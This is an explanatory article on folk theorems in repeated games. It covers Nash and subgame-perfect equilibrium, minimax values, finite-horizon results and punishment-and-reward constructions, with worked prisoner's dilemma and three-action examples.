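# Folk theorems and the strength of equilibrium concepts

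## What an equilibrium claims and what individual rationality requires

In game theory, a folk theorem is a result about how many outcomes can be equilibria. Most folk theorems concern games that the same players play repeatedly, and the usual conclusion is that almost any outcome can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on them. They are called folk theorems because game theorists widely knew the original result in the 1950s, although nobody had published it. Researchers have since proved similar theorems for other settings, such as games in which players commit to a strategy before play begins.

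To state such a theorem exactly, one needs to know what an equilibrium is and how low the other players can push someone's payoff.

### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of two or more players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player will do at every point where they might have to choose. The payoffs measure how much a player values an outcome, all things considered, so they can reflect a concern for fairness or a dislike of feeling guilty. Standard theory does not involve comparing one player's payoffs with another's.

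The running example is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If both cooperate, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

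A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) test for this by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies simultaneously. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection passes this test. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, so any player who had announced "cooperate" would want to reconsider. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium.

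Players can also randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their ordinary ("pure") strategies. Some games have no equilibrium without mixed strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a penny from the other if the coins match, and loses a penny if they differ. For any pair of pure strategies, the loser would do better by switching. If both players toss fair coins, each has an expected payoff of 0 and neither can do better by switching. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

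### What a solution concept is for

Nash equilibrium is a solution concept, a rule that picks out some of a game's possible outcomes as its solutions. Holt and Roth describe several uses for such a rule. One is advice. If an adviser tells every player what to do and the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it when everyone else follows it. A second use is prediction, either because perfectly rational players could work out the advice for themselves or because people who keep adjusting to one another may eventually settle at an equilibrium. An equilibrium can also serve as an agreement that needs no court to enforce it, since each party wants to keep to it as long as the others do.

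Nash equilibrium sometimes predicts behavior poorly. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that players might not behave as Nash's definition suggested. Holt and Roth report that players in that experiment and many later ones often cooperated at least some of the time. This is an empirical problem, and it may have more to do with what people value or how they learn than with the definition.

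A solution concept can also fail in two ways before anyone runs an experiment. The first is by admitting too many outcomes. In the stag hunt, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters get 2 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Telling the hunters to "play an equilibrium" therefore doesn't tell them which animal to hunt, and an observer who expects an equilibrium can't predict which one will occur. The problem is worse under a folk theorem, where there are infinitely many equilibria, spread over nearly everything that could happen.

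An equilibrium concept can also be so strict that some games have no equilibrium. Matching pennies, for example, has no Nash equilibrium if players cannot randomize. Nash's existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium in finite games when randomizing is allowed, but it does not guarantee one under every stricter concept. The economist Reinhard Selten regarded Nash's conditions as necessary but not sufficient for good advice to rational players, and looked for refinements, which keep only some of the equilibria of a weaker concept. Holt and Roth describe the aim as discarding the superfluous equilibria while keeping a *nonempty* subset, and much of the difficulty is in ensuring that at least one equilibrium remains.

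### Empty threats and subgames

Selten's best-known refinement concerns threats. Suppose player 1 chooses Up or Down, and player 2 sees that choice and then chooses Left or Right. After Up, player 2 gets 2 from Left and 0 from Right. After Down, player 2 gets −1 from Left and 3 from Right. Player 1 gets 1 from Up followed by Left, 2 from Down followed by Right, and at most 1 from Down followed by Left.

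If both players reason sensibly, player 1 goes Down, player 2 answers Right, and they get 2 and 3. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out another Nash equilibrium, in which player 2 plans to answer Left no matter what and player 1 therefore goes Up. Player 2's plan is a best response to Up because the part about Down is never carried out and so doesn't affect player 2's payoff. The threat is empty, because if player 1 did go Down, carrying it out would leave player 2 with −1 instead of 3. Nash's definition puts no condition on behaviour at points that play does not reach, so it allows the threat.

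Subgame perfection solves this problem by requiring best responses at those points too. A subgame is everything that can follow from a point at which all the players know what has happened so far. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a strategy profile (a list of strategies, one per player) that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. This rules out the equilibrium with the empty threat in the example, because the only equilibrium after Down is for player 2 to choose Right.

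A subgame, the part of a game that remains after some history, may have several equilibria of its own, called continuation equilibria. Subgame perfection requires the players' plans to select one of these but doesn't restrict which one.

### Feasible payoffs

Now let the players meet again and again. The game they play in each round is the stage game, and in every round they can see everything that happened before. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one, so a patient player has a δ close to 1. If player *i* receives $u_i(t)$ in round $t$, counting from 0, the player's average payoff is

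$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}u_i(t).$$

The factor $1-\delta$ puts payoffs in the repeated game on the same scale as payoffs in the stage game, so a player who gets 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2.

Feasible payoffs are the payoff lists that players can obtain as averages of the stage game's outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical, the feasible set is the filled-in kite with corners (0, 0), (3, −1), (2, 2) and (−1, 3). Players can reach a point inside the kite by alternating among the four outcomes or by letting a public coin toss decide which one to play. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, notes that some games have feasible payoffs that independent randomizing in a single round cannot produce, because the players have to coordinate their choices. He also cites a 1986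 result by Sorin that sufficiently patient players can obtain the desired average exactly without a coin, by playing a suitable fixed sequence of outcomes.

### The minimax value

Some feasible points give a player less than they can guarantee themselves. At (3, −1), player 2 cooperates forever and player 1 never does. This cannot be an equilibrium, because player 2 can stop cooperating and get at least 0.

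The minimax value generalizes this observation. It is the lowest payoff that the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible:

$$\underline{v}_i=\min_{\alpha_{-i}}\ \max_{a_i}\ u_i(a_i,\alpha_{-i}).$$

Here $\alpha_{-i}$ stands for the others' strategies, which may be mixed, and $a_i$ for player *i*'s reply. The order of the minimum and maximum matters because player *i* replies knowing the others' strategies, but not which actions any randomization will select. In the prisoner's dilemma, if player 2 cooperates with probability *q*, player 1's best reply is to defect, which earns 3*q*. Player 2 minimizes this by setting *q* = 0, so player 1's minimax value is 0, and by symmetry so is player 2's.

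A player's minimax value can be lower when opponents can use mixed strategies. In Manea's example of matching pennies, the value would be 1 with pure strategies, because a player who can reply to a definite choice always wins, but an opponent who tosses a fair coin lowers it to 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax value equals the payoff from the one-shot equilibrium. This isn't true of games in general, and a reader who assumes it is will underestimate the range of payoffs that folk theorems support. Farrell and Maskin also study a duopoly in which two firms produce at no cost and sell at a price of 2 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces 2/3 and earns 4/9. But either firm can drive the price to zero by producing 2, and its rival then earns nothing whatever it does. The minimax value is therefore 0, well below the equilibrium payoff.

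A payoff list is individually rational if it gives every player at least that player's minimax value. In the prisoner's dilemma, this requirement removes the two tips of the kite-shaped payoff region where one player's payoff is negative, leaving a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3).

The most player 1 can get in that region is 8/3. Let *p* and *q* be the (discounted) shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so player 1 averages 3*q* − *p* and player 2 averages 3*p* − *q*. Player 2 must get at least 0, so *p* has to be at least *q*/3, and player 1 then gets at most 8*q*/3, which is at most 8/3. Player 1 gets 8/3 when player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates a third of the time. The payoffs are then (2, 2) a third of the time and (3, −1) the rest of the time.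 Player 2 averages exactly 0, the least it can get without having a reason to abandon the arrangement.

### Why no equilibrium pays less

No Nash equilibrium of the stage game or of the repeated game can pay a player less than the minimax value. The proof takes two lines:

After any history, player *i* can play a best reply to what the others' strategies prescribe for that round, which earns at least $\underline{v}_i$ in expectation. Doing so in every round gives an average payoff of at least $\underline{v}_i$, so a strategy that earns less is not a best response.

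The others' reactions to this behaviour make no difference, because the minimax value already reflects the worst they can do in each round. The proof also does not depend on whether their threats are credible. It applies to every Nash equilibrium, and therefore to every refinement of Nash equilibrium.

A player's minmax payoff is calculated assuming that the other players randomize independently. With three or more players, two of them might coordinate using a signal that the third cannot see. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that such hidden coordination can sometimes push the third player's payoff even lower. They set this case aside, as does most of the literature on repeated games.

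Any equilibrium payoff must therefore be feasible and individually rational. A folk theorem is the converse claim that all, or nearly all, payoffs meeting these two conditions are equilibrium payoffs. The word "nearly" is often needed because many versions require each player to get strictly more than the minimax value. Fudenberg and Maskin define their individually rational set that way, so their theorem covers payoffs arbitrarily close to 8/3 but not the corner itself. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) describes feasibility and individual rationality as the "two minimal requirements" common to all folk theorems.

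A folk theorem therefore claims that the set of equilibrium payoffs is essentially as large as it could be. The two-line argument rules out certain outcomes, and equilibrium analysis rules out essentially no others. In the prisoner's dilemma played once, the only equilibrium payoff is (0, 0). If sufficiently patient players repeat the game forever, the equilibrium payoffs fill the four-sided region, apart from some of its edge, and that region makes up two thirds of the kite's area. It includes the payoffs from mutual cooperation, from permanent mutual defection, and from an arrangement that gives 2.6 to player 1 and 0.1 to player 2.

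### The weak test and the strong test

The size of the equilibrium set depends a good deal on what players expect to happen after a deviation, which is any departure from the prescribed strategy. When several continuation equilibria could follow, a theorist has to decide how many of them must make the deviation unprofitable. *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (Han 2021) contrasts two answers in a setting where several sellers or employers design contracts for the same group of people. The weak test requires the deviation to be unprofitable in at least one possible continuation equilibrium, while the strong test requires it to be unprofitable in all of them. Subgame-perfect equilibrium applies only the weak test, so one continuation equilibrium that is bad enough for the deviator is a sufficient threat, even if the deviator would profit in others that could follow the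 same history.

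## How one bad continuation equilibrium deters a deviation

The smallest setting in which a continuation equilibrium can serve as a threat has two stages. The players play one game, see what everyone did, and then play a second game. For a given player, let

- $u$ be the first-stage payoff if everyone follows the plan,
- $d$ be the highest first-stage payoff the player can get by departing from it,
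- $v$ be the second-stage payoff if nobody has departed from it,
- $V$ be the set of payoffs the player can receive in equilibria of the second game.

Under subgame perfection, both $v$ and the payoff that follows a deviation must belong to $V$. The equilibrium that hurts the deviator most pays $\min V$, so a plan can deter the deviation exactly when

$$u+v\;\ge\; d+\min V.$$

The weak test requires $d-u\le v-\min V$, meaning that the gain from deviating must not exceed the gap between the reward and the worst punishment. (With discounting, δ multiplies $v$ and $\min V$.) Since $v$ is at most $\max V$, no threat can deter a gain larger than $\max V-\min V$. Only this spread matters, so adding 100 to every second-stage payoff would not change which deviations can be deterred.

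The inequality must hold for every player, with the same second-stage equilibrium as everyone's reward. The punishments can differ because the players see who deviated and can switch to the equilibrium that is worst for that player.

### A three-action game played twice

Ismail (2022), in *Credible equilibrium*, gives an example that two players play twice, adding up their payoffs from the two rounds.

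| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **E** | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both players choose C, each gets 4. This is not an equilibrium of the game played once, because either player could switch to E and get 5. The two pure equilibria are EE, where both play E and get 3 each, and DD, where both play D and get 1 each.

When the players meet twice, they can play CC in the first round. The plan is to play C first, then E if both players chose C and D otherwise. A player who follows the plan gets 4 + 3 = 7, while one who switches to E in the first round gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in the next, for a total of 5 + 1 = 6. Neither player wants to depart from the plan in the second round either, since E is the best reply to E and D is the best reply to D.

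A mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses D with probability 3/4 and E with probability 1/4, is worse than DD. Against that mixture D pays 3/4, E pays 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, and C pays 0. So $V$ contains 3, 1 and 3/4, and the largest gain that a threat can deter is 3 − 3/4 = 9/4. Since 3/4 is also the minimax value of this game, no punishment of any kind could be harsher. The difference between the two punishments matters if the players are impatient, because the threat of DD supports CC when δ is at least 1/2, while the mixed equilibrium supports it when δ is at least 4/9.

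Without discounting, the nine pure outcomes fare as follows in the first round.

| First-round outcome | Largest gain from deviating | Possible in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | Yes |
| DD | 0 | Yes |
| EE | 0 | Yes |
| C against E | 3 (the C player switches to E) | No |
| D against E | 3 (the D player switches to E) | No |
| C against D | 5 (the D player switches to E) | No |

Adding a third round removes all of these restrictions. The last two rounds can then give each player a total of 7, from CC followed by EE, or as little as 3/2, from the mixed equilibrium played twice. The difference of 5.5 exceeds the largest gain in the table, which is 5, so any of the nine outcomes can occur in the first round. The reward of 7 depends on the threat that made CC possible in the two-round game. Threats near the end of a game make larger rewards available earlier, and these rewards deter deviations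 with larger gains.

### When the second game has one equilibrium payoff

If $V$ has only one member, then $v=\min V$ and the weak test reduces to $u\ge d$. Every player must then play a best response in the first stage, as if there were no second stage.

The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Suppose two players play the version from the previous section exactly 100 times, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. In round 100, both defect because no later round can be affected. In round 99, both know they will get 0 in the next round whatever they do now, so they defect again to gain 1. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This method of solving a game from its last move, called backward induction, shows that always defecting is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, as *Backward Induction for Repeated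 Games* (2018) also states. The players end up with 0 each, when they could have had 200 each by always cooperating. If the game has no last round, backward induction can't be applied, and cooperation becomes possible for patient players.

The argument extends to any stage game that has a single equilibrium payoff for each player: in every round, the players must play an equilibrium of the stage game. Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, work out exactly when two players can do anything else. There are two ways it can happen:

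- Both players have more than one equilibrium payoff in the stage game, and at least one outcome of the stage game is not an equilibrium.
- Only one player has more than one equilibrium payoff, and there is some outcome in which the other player is choosing a best response but this player is not.

The second condition is there because nobody can threaten a player whose later payoff is fixed. That player must have nothing to gain by deviating in the current round, so only the other player can give up payoff in that round. In one of Yang and Rinard's examples, the column player gets 1 whatever happens. The row player gives up 1 in the first round because the column player would otherwise choose an equilibrium that lowers the row player's payoff by 2 in the second.

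By choosing the payoffs, Yang and Rinard can construct games in which the minimum number of rounds needed for any non-equilibrium play is as large as they like. In these games, a player must sacrifice a lot in one round, and each later round can make up at most 1 unit of that loss.

In the finite prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails because the last round has only one equilibrium payoff. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) adds a final stage that has several. In its version of the dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 3. Each player puts money into a joint account at the start, and the account grows with interest to a total of 6 by the end. The players then simultaneously announce how to divide the 6. They get it if their announcements match and lose it if they don't. Every division is an equilibrium of this final stage, because a player who announces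 anything different gets nothing. The players can therefore plan to split the money equally if nobody defects and to give a defector none of it, so a defector loses 3. If the game is long and the players are patient, this is enough to sustain any feasible, individually rational payoffs in the dilemma. The initial deposits can be tiny, since they have a long time to grow.

### The folk theorem for long finite games

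The three-action game already has several equilibria, so it needs no extra stage. Suppose the players play it 101 times. For the first 100 rounds, they repeat a five-round block. In the first four rounds of each block, player 1 plays E and player 2 plays C, so player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 0. In the fifth, both play C. In round 101, both play E. If either player departs from this plan, both play the mixed equilibrium in every remaining round.

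Player 2 gets nothing in 80 of the 101 rounds, and could gain 3 in any of them by playing E. The reason to deviate is strongest in round 96, at the start of the last block. Following the plan from there gives player 2 payoffs of 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 and 3, a total of 7. Deviating gives 3 at once and then 3/4 in each of the five remaining rounds, a total of 6.75. Deviating is less attractive in earlier blocks, because each extra block is worth 4 to player 2 under the plan and only 3.75 under the punishment. Player 1 has a reason to deviate only when both players are supposed to play C, and would lose far more than the 1 gained.

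The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 averages about 4.78 per round and player 2 about 0.82, close to the minimax value of 0.75. The equilibrium depends on round 101, because without it player 2 could expect only 4 from following the plan in round 96 and could get 6 by deviating.

Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved the general result. If the game is long enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium has average payoffs as close as one likes to any feasible, individually rational payoffs of the stage game. The theorem has two conditions:

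- Each player has at least two different payoffs in equilibria of the stage game.
- The set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

The example above is unusually easy because the mixed equilibrium also holds both players to their minimax values. In most games, holding someone to the minimax value is not an equilibrium of the stage game, and the players who do it may pay a price. They need a reason to go through with it. The proof in Benoît and Krishna's 1996 paper handles this by dividing the game into a long main phase and a short final phase, and specifying play as follows:

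1. If nobody deviates, the players choose the target outcome throughout the main phase. In the final phase they cycle through stage-game equilibria, including each player's best one.
2. If someone deviates early, the others hold that player to the minimax value for a fixed number of rounds. Everyone then moves to an outcome that pays the deviator less than the target did. It also pays the punishers more than they would get if they had refused to punish and become the next to suffer. Anyone who does refuse becomes the new target of punishment.
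3. If someone deviates near the end of the main phase, there isn't time for all this. The players choose a stage-game equilibrium for the rest of the main phase, and then repeat the deviator's worst equilibrium throughout the final phase.

The final phase only has to deter deviations in the last part of the main phase. The length of the final phase depends on the target payoffs, not on the total number of rounds. As the game gets longer, the final phase makes up a smaller share of it, and the average payoffs approach the target.

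The dimension condition ensures that the players can punish one person without equally punishing those who carry out the punishment. Yang and Rinard discuss a three-player example, due to Benoît and Krishna, in which this is impossible. Every player has several equilibrium payoffs and a minimax value of 0, but players 2 and 3 always receive equal payoffs. Whatever the three are supposed to do in a given round, either player 2 or player 3 can act so that both get at least 1/2. The player whose help is needed for the punishment also suffers from it and can stop it. Players 2 and 3 therefore average at least 1/2 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, so payoffs between 0 and 1/2 are unattainable however long the game lasts.

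### Weaker conditions and noisier observation

Later work weakened both conditions. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) replaced the dimension condition with the requirement that no player's payoff function is a positive multiple of another's plus a constant. Two-player games need no such condition.

Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, then showed that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. In Smith's three-player example, only player 3 has two, namely 2 and 3. Over enough final rounds, the others can use that difference to make player 3 choose an action that player 3 would otherwise avoid. This leaves players 1 and 2 in a different game, whose equilibrium gives player 2 a payoff of 1 instead of the usual 2, so player 2 also has something to lose. Players 2 and 3 can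 then both be made to hold player 1 to 0 instead of 2, which gives player 1 something to lose as well. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one equilibrium payoff once the game lasts 5 rounds, and player 1 once it lasts 19.

Smith calls this condition "recursively distinct Nash payoffs" and proves that the folk theorem holds if and only if the chain eventually reaches every player. (If some players have equivalent payoff functions, the theorem uses a higher floor than the ordinary minimax value.) Players the chain never reaches get their one stage-game equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, no matter how many rounds there are.

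The theorem is correct, but the original proof has a gap. *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"* (Demeze-Jouatsa, 2018) shows that Smith's strategies can fail when two players have equivalent payoffs. In the counterexample, one of them repeatedly provokes the punishment and earns about 8/5 per round instead of the planned 3/2. The paper also gives a different proof of the theorem. *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (Demeze-Jouatsa, 2020) characterizes the limiting payoffs of pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibria for every finitely repeated game, including those where the folk theorem fails.

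All these results assume that the players see exactly what everyone did. Hörner and Renault (2023), in *A folk theorem for finitely repeated games with public monitoring*, study players who see only a public signal that depends partly on their actions and partly on chance. Two stage-game equilibrium payoffs per player are then not enough for a folk theorem. In one of their three-player games, the stage-game equilibria pay either (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). The folk theorem would hold if the players could see one another's actions, but with the noisy signal, the equilibrium payoffs all lie on the line between those two points. This is because a bad signal may not reveal who deviated, and any continuation that punishes players 1 and 2 rewards player 3. Hörner and Renault's folk theorem therefore requires a richer set of stage-game equilibria and conditions on what the signals reveal.

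### What the players have to expect

The weak test also assumes that a deviator expects the punishment. In the twice-played game, the second round is the same whether or not anyone deviated in the first, so EE is still an equilibrium after a deviation and still pays both players more than DD. A player who expects EE in either case would get 5 + 3 = 8 from deviating and 7 from following the plan. If the player expects DD with probability $p$ after deviating and EE otherwise, deviating pays $8-2p$ on average, so the threat deters the deviation only if $p$ is at least 1/2.

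Subgame-perfect equilibrium sets $p$ equal to 1, which assumes that the players are certain, and agree, about which equilibrium will follow each history. The payoffs of the second game don't justify that certainty, since they are equally consistent with EE. Ismail's related objection is that the threat of DD is not credible, because a player who carries it out gets 1 in a round that could have paid 3.

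Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, point out that equilibria of this kind may not survive if the players can renegotiate after a deviation. In the 101-round example, a deviation in the first round would leave each player with an expected total of 75 over the next 100 rounds. If they agreed to play EE in every round instead, which is also an equilibrium, each would get 300.

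## Folk theorems for repeated games: from Nash to subgame-perfect equilibrium

Credible threats in a finite game depend on there being several equilibria near the end. A game without a known last round has no such requirement, because there is always a possible later round in which to punish. The game does not have to last forever for this to apply. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, splits the discount factor into two parts. If players discount payoffs at rate ρ per round, and the game ends after any given round with probability ω, then δ = (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ). With ω at 1/8, the game lasts eight rounds on average, but players who find it still going after seven rounds expect eight more. They can't use backward induction because there is no known last round to start from. But the chance of ending has to stay small. If it rises toward one, as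 a person's chance of dying does, the folk theorem can fail even though no round is certain to be the last.

### Punishing forever

The original folk theorem is about Nash equilibrium, and its proof is short. Pick any feasible payoffs that give every player *i* more than the minimax value, so that $v_i>\underline{v}_i$. The players adopt this plan:

1. Play the actions that produce the target payoffs, as long as everyone has done so in the past.
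2. If player *i* departs from them, hold player *i* to the minimax value in every later round.

If two players depart in the same round, everyone ignores it, since Nash equilibrium only asks whether one player can gain by deviating alone.

Let $b_i$ be player *i*'s highest payoff in the stage game. A deviator gets at most $b_i$ once and the minimax value from then on, so deviating doesn't pay if

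$$v_i\ge(1-\delta)\,b_i+\delta\,\underline{v}_i,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{b_i-v_i}{b_i-\underline{v}_i}.$$

The fraction is below 1 because $v_i$ exceeds $\underline{v}_i$, so sufficiently patient players keep to the plan. The fraction equals (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or 1/3, for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The calculation changes a little if the players use a public random draw to reach their target, because a player sees an unlucky draw before deciding whether to comply. For example, a draw can give player 1 an average of 2.6 and player 2 an average of 0.1 by selecting mutual cooperation 36.25% of the time, cooperation by player 2 alone 62.5% of the time, and mutual defection otherwise. Whenever player 2 is supposed to cooperate, defecting gains 1 now and forfeits an average of 0.1 in each later round. Player 2 complies if 0.1δ ≥ 1 − δ, so δ must be at least 10/11.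 If the target gave player 2 only 0.01, δ would have to be at least 100/101. In the theorem, the target is fixed first and the required patience depends on it, and no single δ below 1 is enough for every target.

In the prisoner's dilemma the threat is credible because permanent defection is itself an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example where the threat is not credible. In their game, each player either keeps the peace or fights, and fighting always hurts the player who does it.

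| | Player 2 keeps the peace | Player 2 fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps the peace** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1 fights** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A player hurts the other most by fighting, and the best reply to fighting is to keep the peace, so the minimax value is 0. A payoff of 0.1 each is therefore individually rational. The players can get it by drawing mutual peace 55% of the time and mutual fighting 45% of the time. When they draw fighting, a player gains 1 by keeping the peace instead, but the threat of getting 0 forever after deters this if δ is at least 10/11.

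But to hold player 1 to 0 after a deviation, player 2 must fight a peaceful opponent in every round, getting −2 each time when keeping the peace would give 1. That −2 is below player 2's own minimax value, and by the two-line argument for individual rationality, no equilibrium of any subgame can give player 2 so little. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational, but Nash equilibrium allows such empty threats.

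### Reverting to an equilibrium of the stage game

The simplest repair is to threaten something that the players would be willing to do. In a 1971 paper, James Friedman had the players respond to any deviation by switching permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game. Playing such an equilibrium in every round, whatever happens, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, so the threat is credible. (Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Maskin point out, but his strategies meet the stricter standard too.)

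If the stage equilibrium pays player *i* the amount $e_i$, the patience requirement is the same as before with $e_i$ in place of $\underline{v}_i$:

$$\delta\ge\frac{b_i-v_i}{b_i-e_i}.$$

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) builds on this bound to study a harder problem, in which the players agree to randomize but see only the resulting actions. They can't tell for certain whether someone has stopped randomizing as agreed, so they run a statistical test after each round and switch to the stage equilibrium once the evidence of deviation is strong enough. If the chance of ever punishing by mistake is at most γ, the players may lose up to a fraction γ of their target payoffs (on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1). If detection takes τ rounds on average, the patience condition applies to $\delta^{\tau}$ instead of δ, so slow tests only work for very patient players.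 This version yields an approximate Nash equilibrium against players who deviate in the same way every round. A second version, which tests the data in batches, handles any pattern of deviation and comes close to subgame perfection, but doesn't limit the overall chance of punishing by mistake.

Reversion only supports payoffs above those of some stage equilibrium. This restriction has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium payoff equals the minimax value. But in the fighting game, the only stage equilibrium is mutual peace, which gives each player 1, the highest payoff anyone can get. Returning to it is therefore no punishment, so Friedman's theorem supports only perpetual peace, even though payoffs such as 0.1 each are individually rational.

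### Making the players willing to punish

To reach the lower payoffs, the players need punishments harsher than a stage-game equilibrium and a reason to carry them out. In the 1970s, Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein showed how to provide both when players do not discount future payoffs. The other players hold a deviator to the minimax value just long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, and then everyone returns to the original path. A player who refuses to punish is punished next, as is anyone who refuses to punish that player, and so on.

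In the fighting game, with a target of 0.1 each, the numbers get big quickly:

- Deviating gains 1, and each round at 0 costs the deviator 0.1, so the first punishment must last at least 10 rounds.
- The punisher gets −2 in each of those rounds. Deterring a refusal takes a second punishment of at least 219 rounds.
- Carrying out the second punishment is even more costly, so the third must last at least 4,608 rounds.

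Players can always make a punishment heavier by adding rounds if there is no discounting, but with discounting, distant rounds hardly count and the extra rounds eventually add almost nothing. At δ = 0.99, the first punishment has to last 11 rounds, and a punisher who carries it out gets an average payoff of about −0.12 from that point on. Refusing can never leave the punisher with less than 0, so no second punishment is enough to make the punisher comply. At δ = 0.999, the first punisher will comply only under the threat of about 270 rounds of punishment, which nobody would be willing to inflict. Fudenberg and Maskin show that for every δ below 1, the scheme breaks down at some level of punishment.

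With two players, the solution is for both to punish at once. After any deviation, each player uses the strategy that minimaxes the other for a set number of rounds, and then they return to the equilibrium path. If either player deviates during the punishment, it restarts.

In the fighting game a single round is enough. Both players fight, get −1, and go back to averaging 0.1. At the start of the punishment each expects

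$$w=-(1-\delta)+0.1\,\delta,$$

which is at least 0 when δ ≥ 10/11. A player who keeps the peace instead gets 0 now and then faces the same punishment one round later, for a total of δ*w*. That is no better than *w*, so the player fights. The same comparison deters deviations on the original path when the draw calls for fighting. So the payoffs of 0.1 each survive, at exactly the values of δ for which the irrational threat supported them, and this time both players would carry out the threat.

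Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, in every two-player game, sufficiently patient players can get any feasible payoffs above their minimax values in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### Rewarding the punishers

With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that minimaxes everyone at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have the players punish for a while and then reward those who took part. Measure payoffs so that every minimax value is 0, and choose payoffs $v'_i$ that are positive but lower than the targets $v_i$. The strategies are:

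1. Play for the target payoffs until someone deviates.
2. If player *j* deviates, hold *j* to 0 for $N_j$ rounds.
3. After that, switch permanently to an outcome that pays *j* the amount $v'_j$ and every other player *i* the amount $v'_i+\varepsilon$, where ε is a small bonus.

Anyone who deviates during step 2 or step 3 becomes the new player to punish, and step 2 starts over.

A player who deviates from the target gains at most $b_j$ once. Fudenberg and Maskin choose $N_j$ so that $b_j<(1+N_j)\,v'_j$, which makes the later loss larger than the gain for patient players. A player being punished is already playing a best response, so deviating earns at most 0 and delays the move to $v'_j$.

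The punishers also need a reason to punish. Punishing may lower their payoffs a lot in each round, but only for a limited number of rounds, while the bonus for doing so lasts forever. A bonus of 0.1 per round has a total discounted value of 0.1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.99 and 100 when δ is 0.999, so for sufficiently patient players it outweighs any fixed loss. Punishments don't have to get longer at each level, as they did in the scheme without discounting, because a player who refuses to punish loses the bonus permanently.

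As *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) states the result, for any target payoffs above the minimax values there is a threshold discount factor such that, for every higher δ, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs. The equilibrium may differ for each δ.

The dimension condition makes the bonus possible. If the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, the players can always find an outcome that gives everyone except *j* a slightly higher payoff. Abreu and colleagues report a small slip in this construction, which Peter Sorensen of MIT pointed out to them. If a target lies on the lower boundary of the feasible set, there may be no suitable lower payoffs from which to build the rewards. Their own proof avoids this problem.

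Another difficulty is that holding a player to the minimax value may require the punishers to randomize, and the other players see only the actions they end up playing. A punisher who gains more from one action could therefore play it every time. Both papers solve this by reducing the punisher's later payoffs after the more profitable action, by just enough to make the two actions equally good. If one action yields 2 more than the other in this round, then at δ = 0.99 the punisher's later average payoff has to be only about 0.02 lower.

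### When players share the same payoffs

Fudenberg and Maskin also show that the theorem can fail without the dimension condition. In their example, three players each choose A or B. Everyone gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Each player's minimax value is 0, because the other two can choose different actions, which prevents a three-way match whatever the player does.

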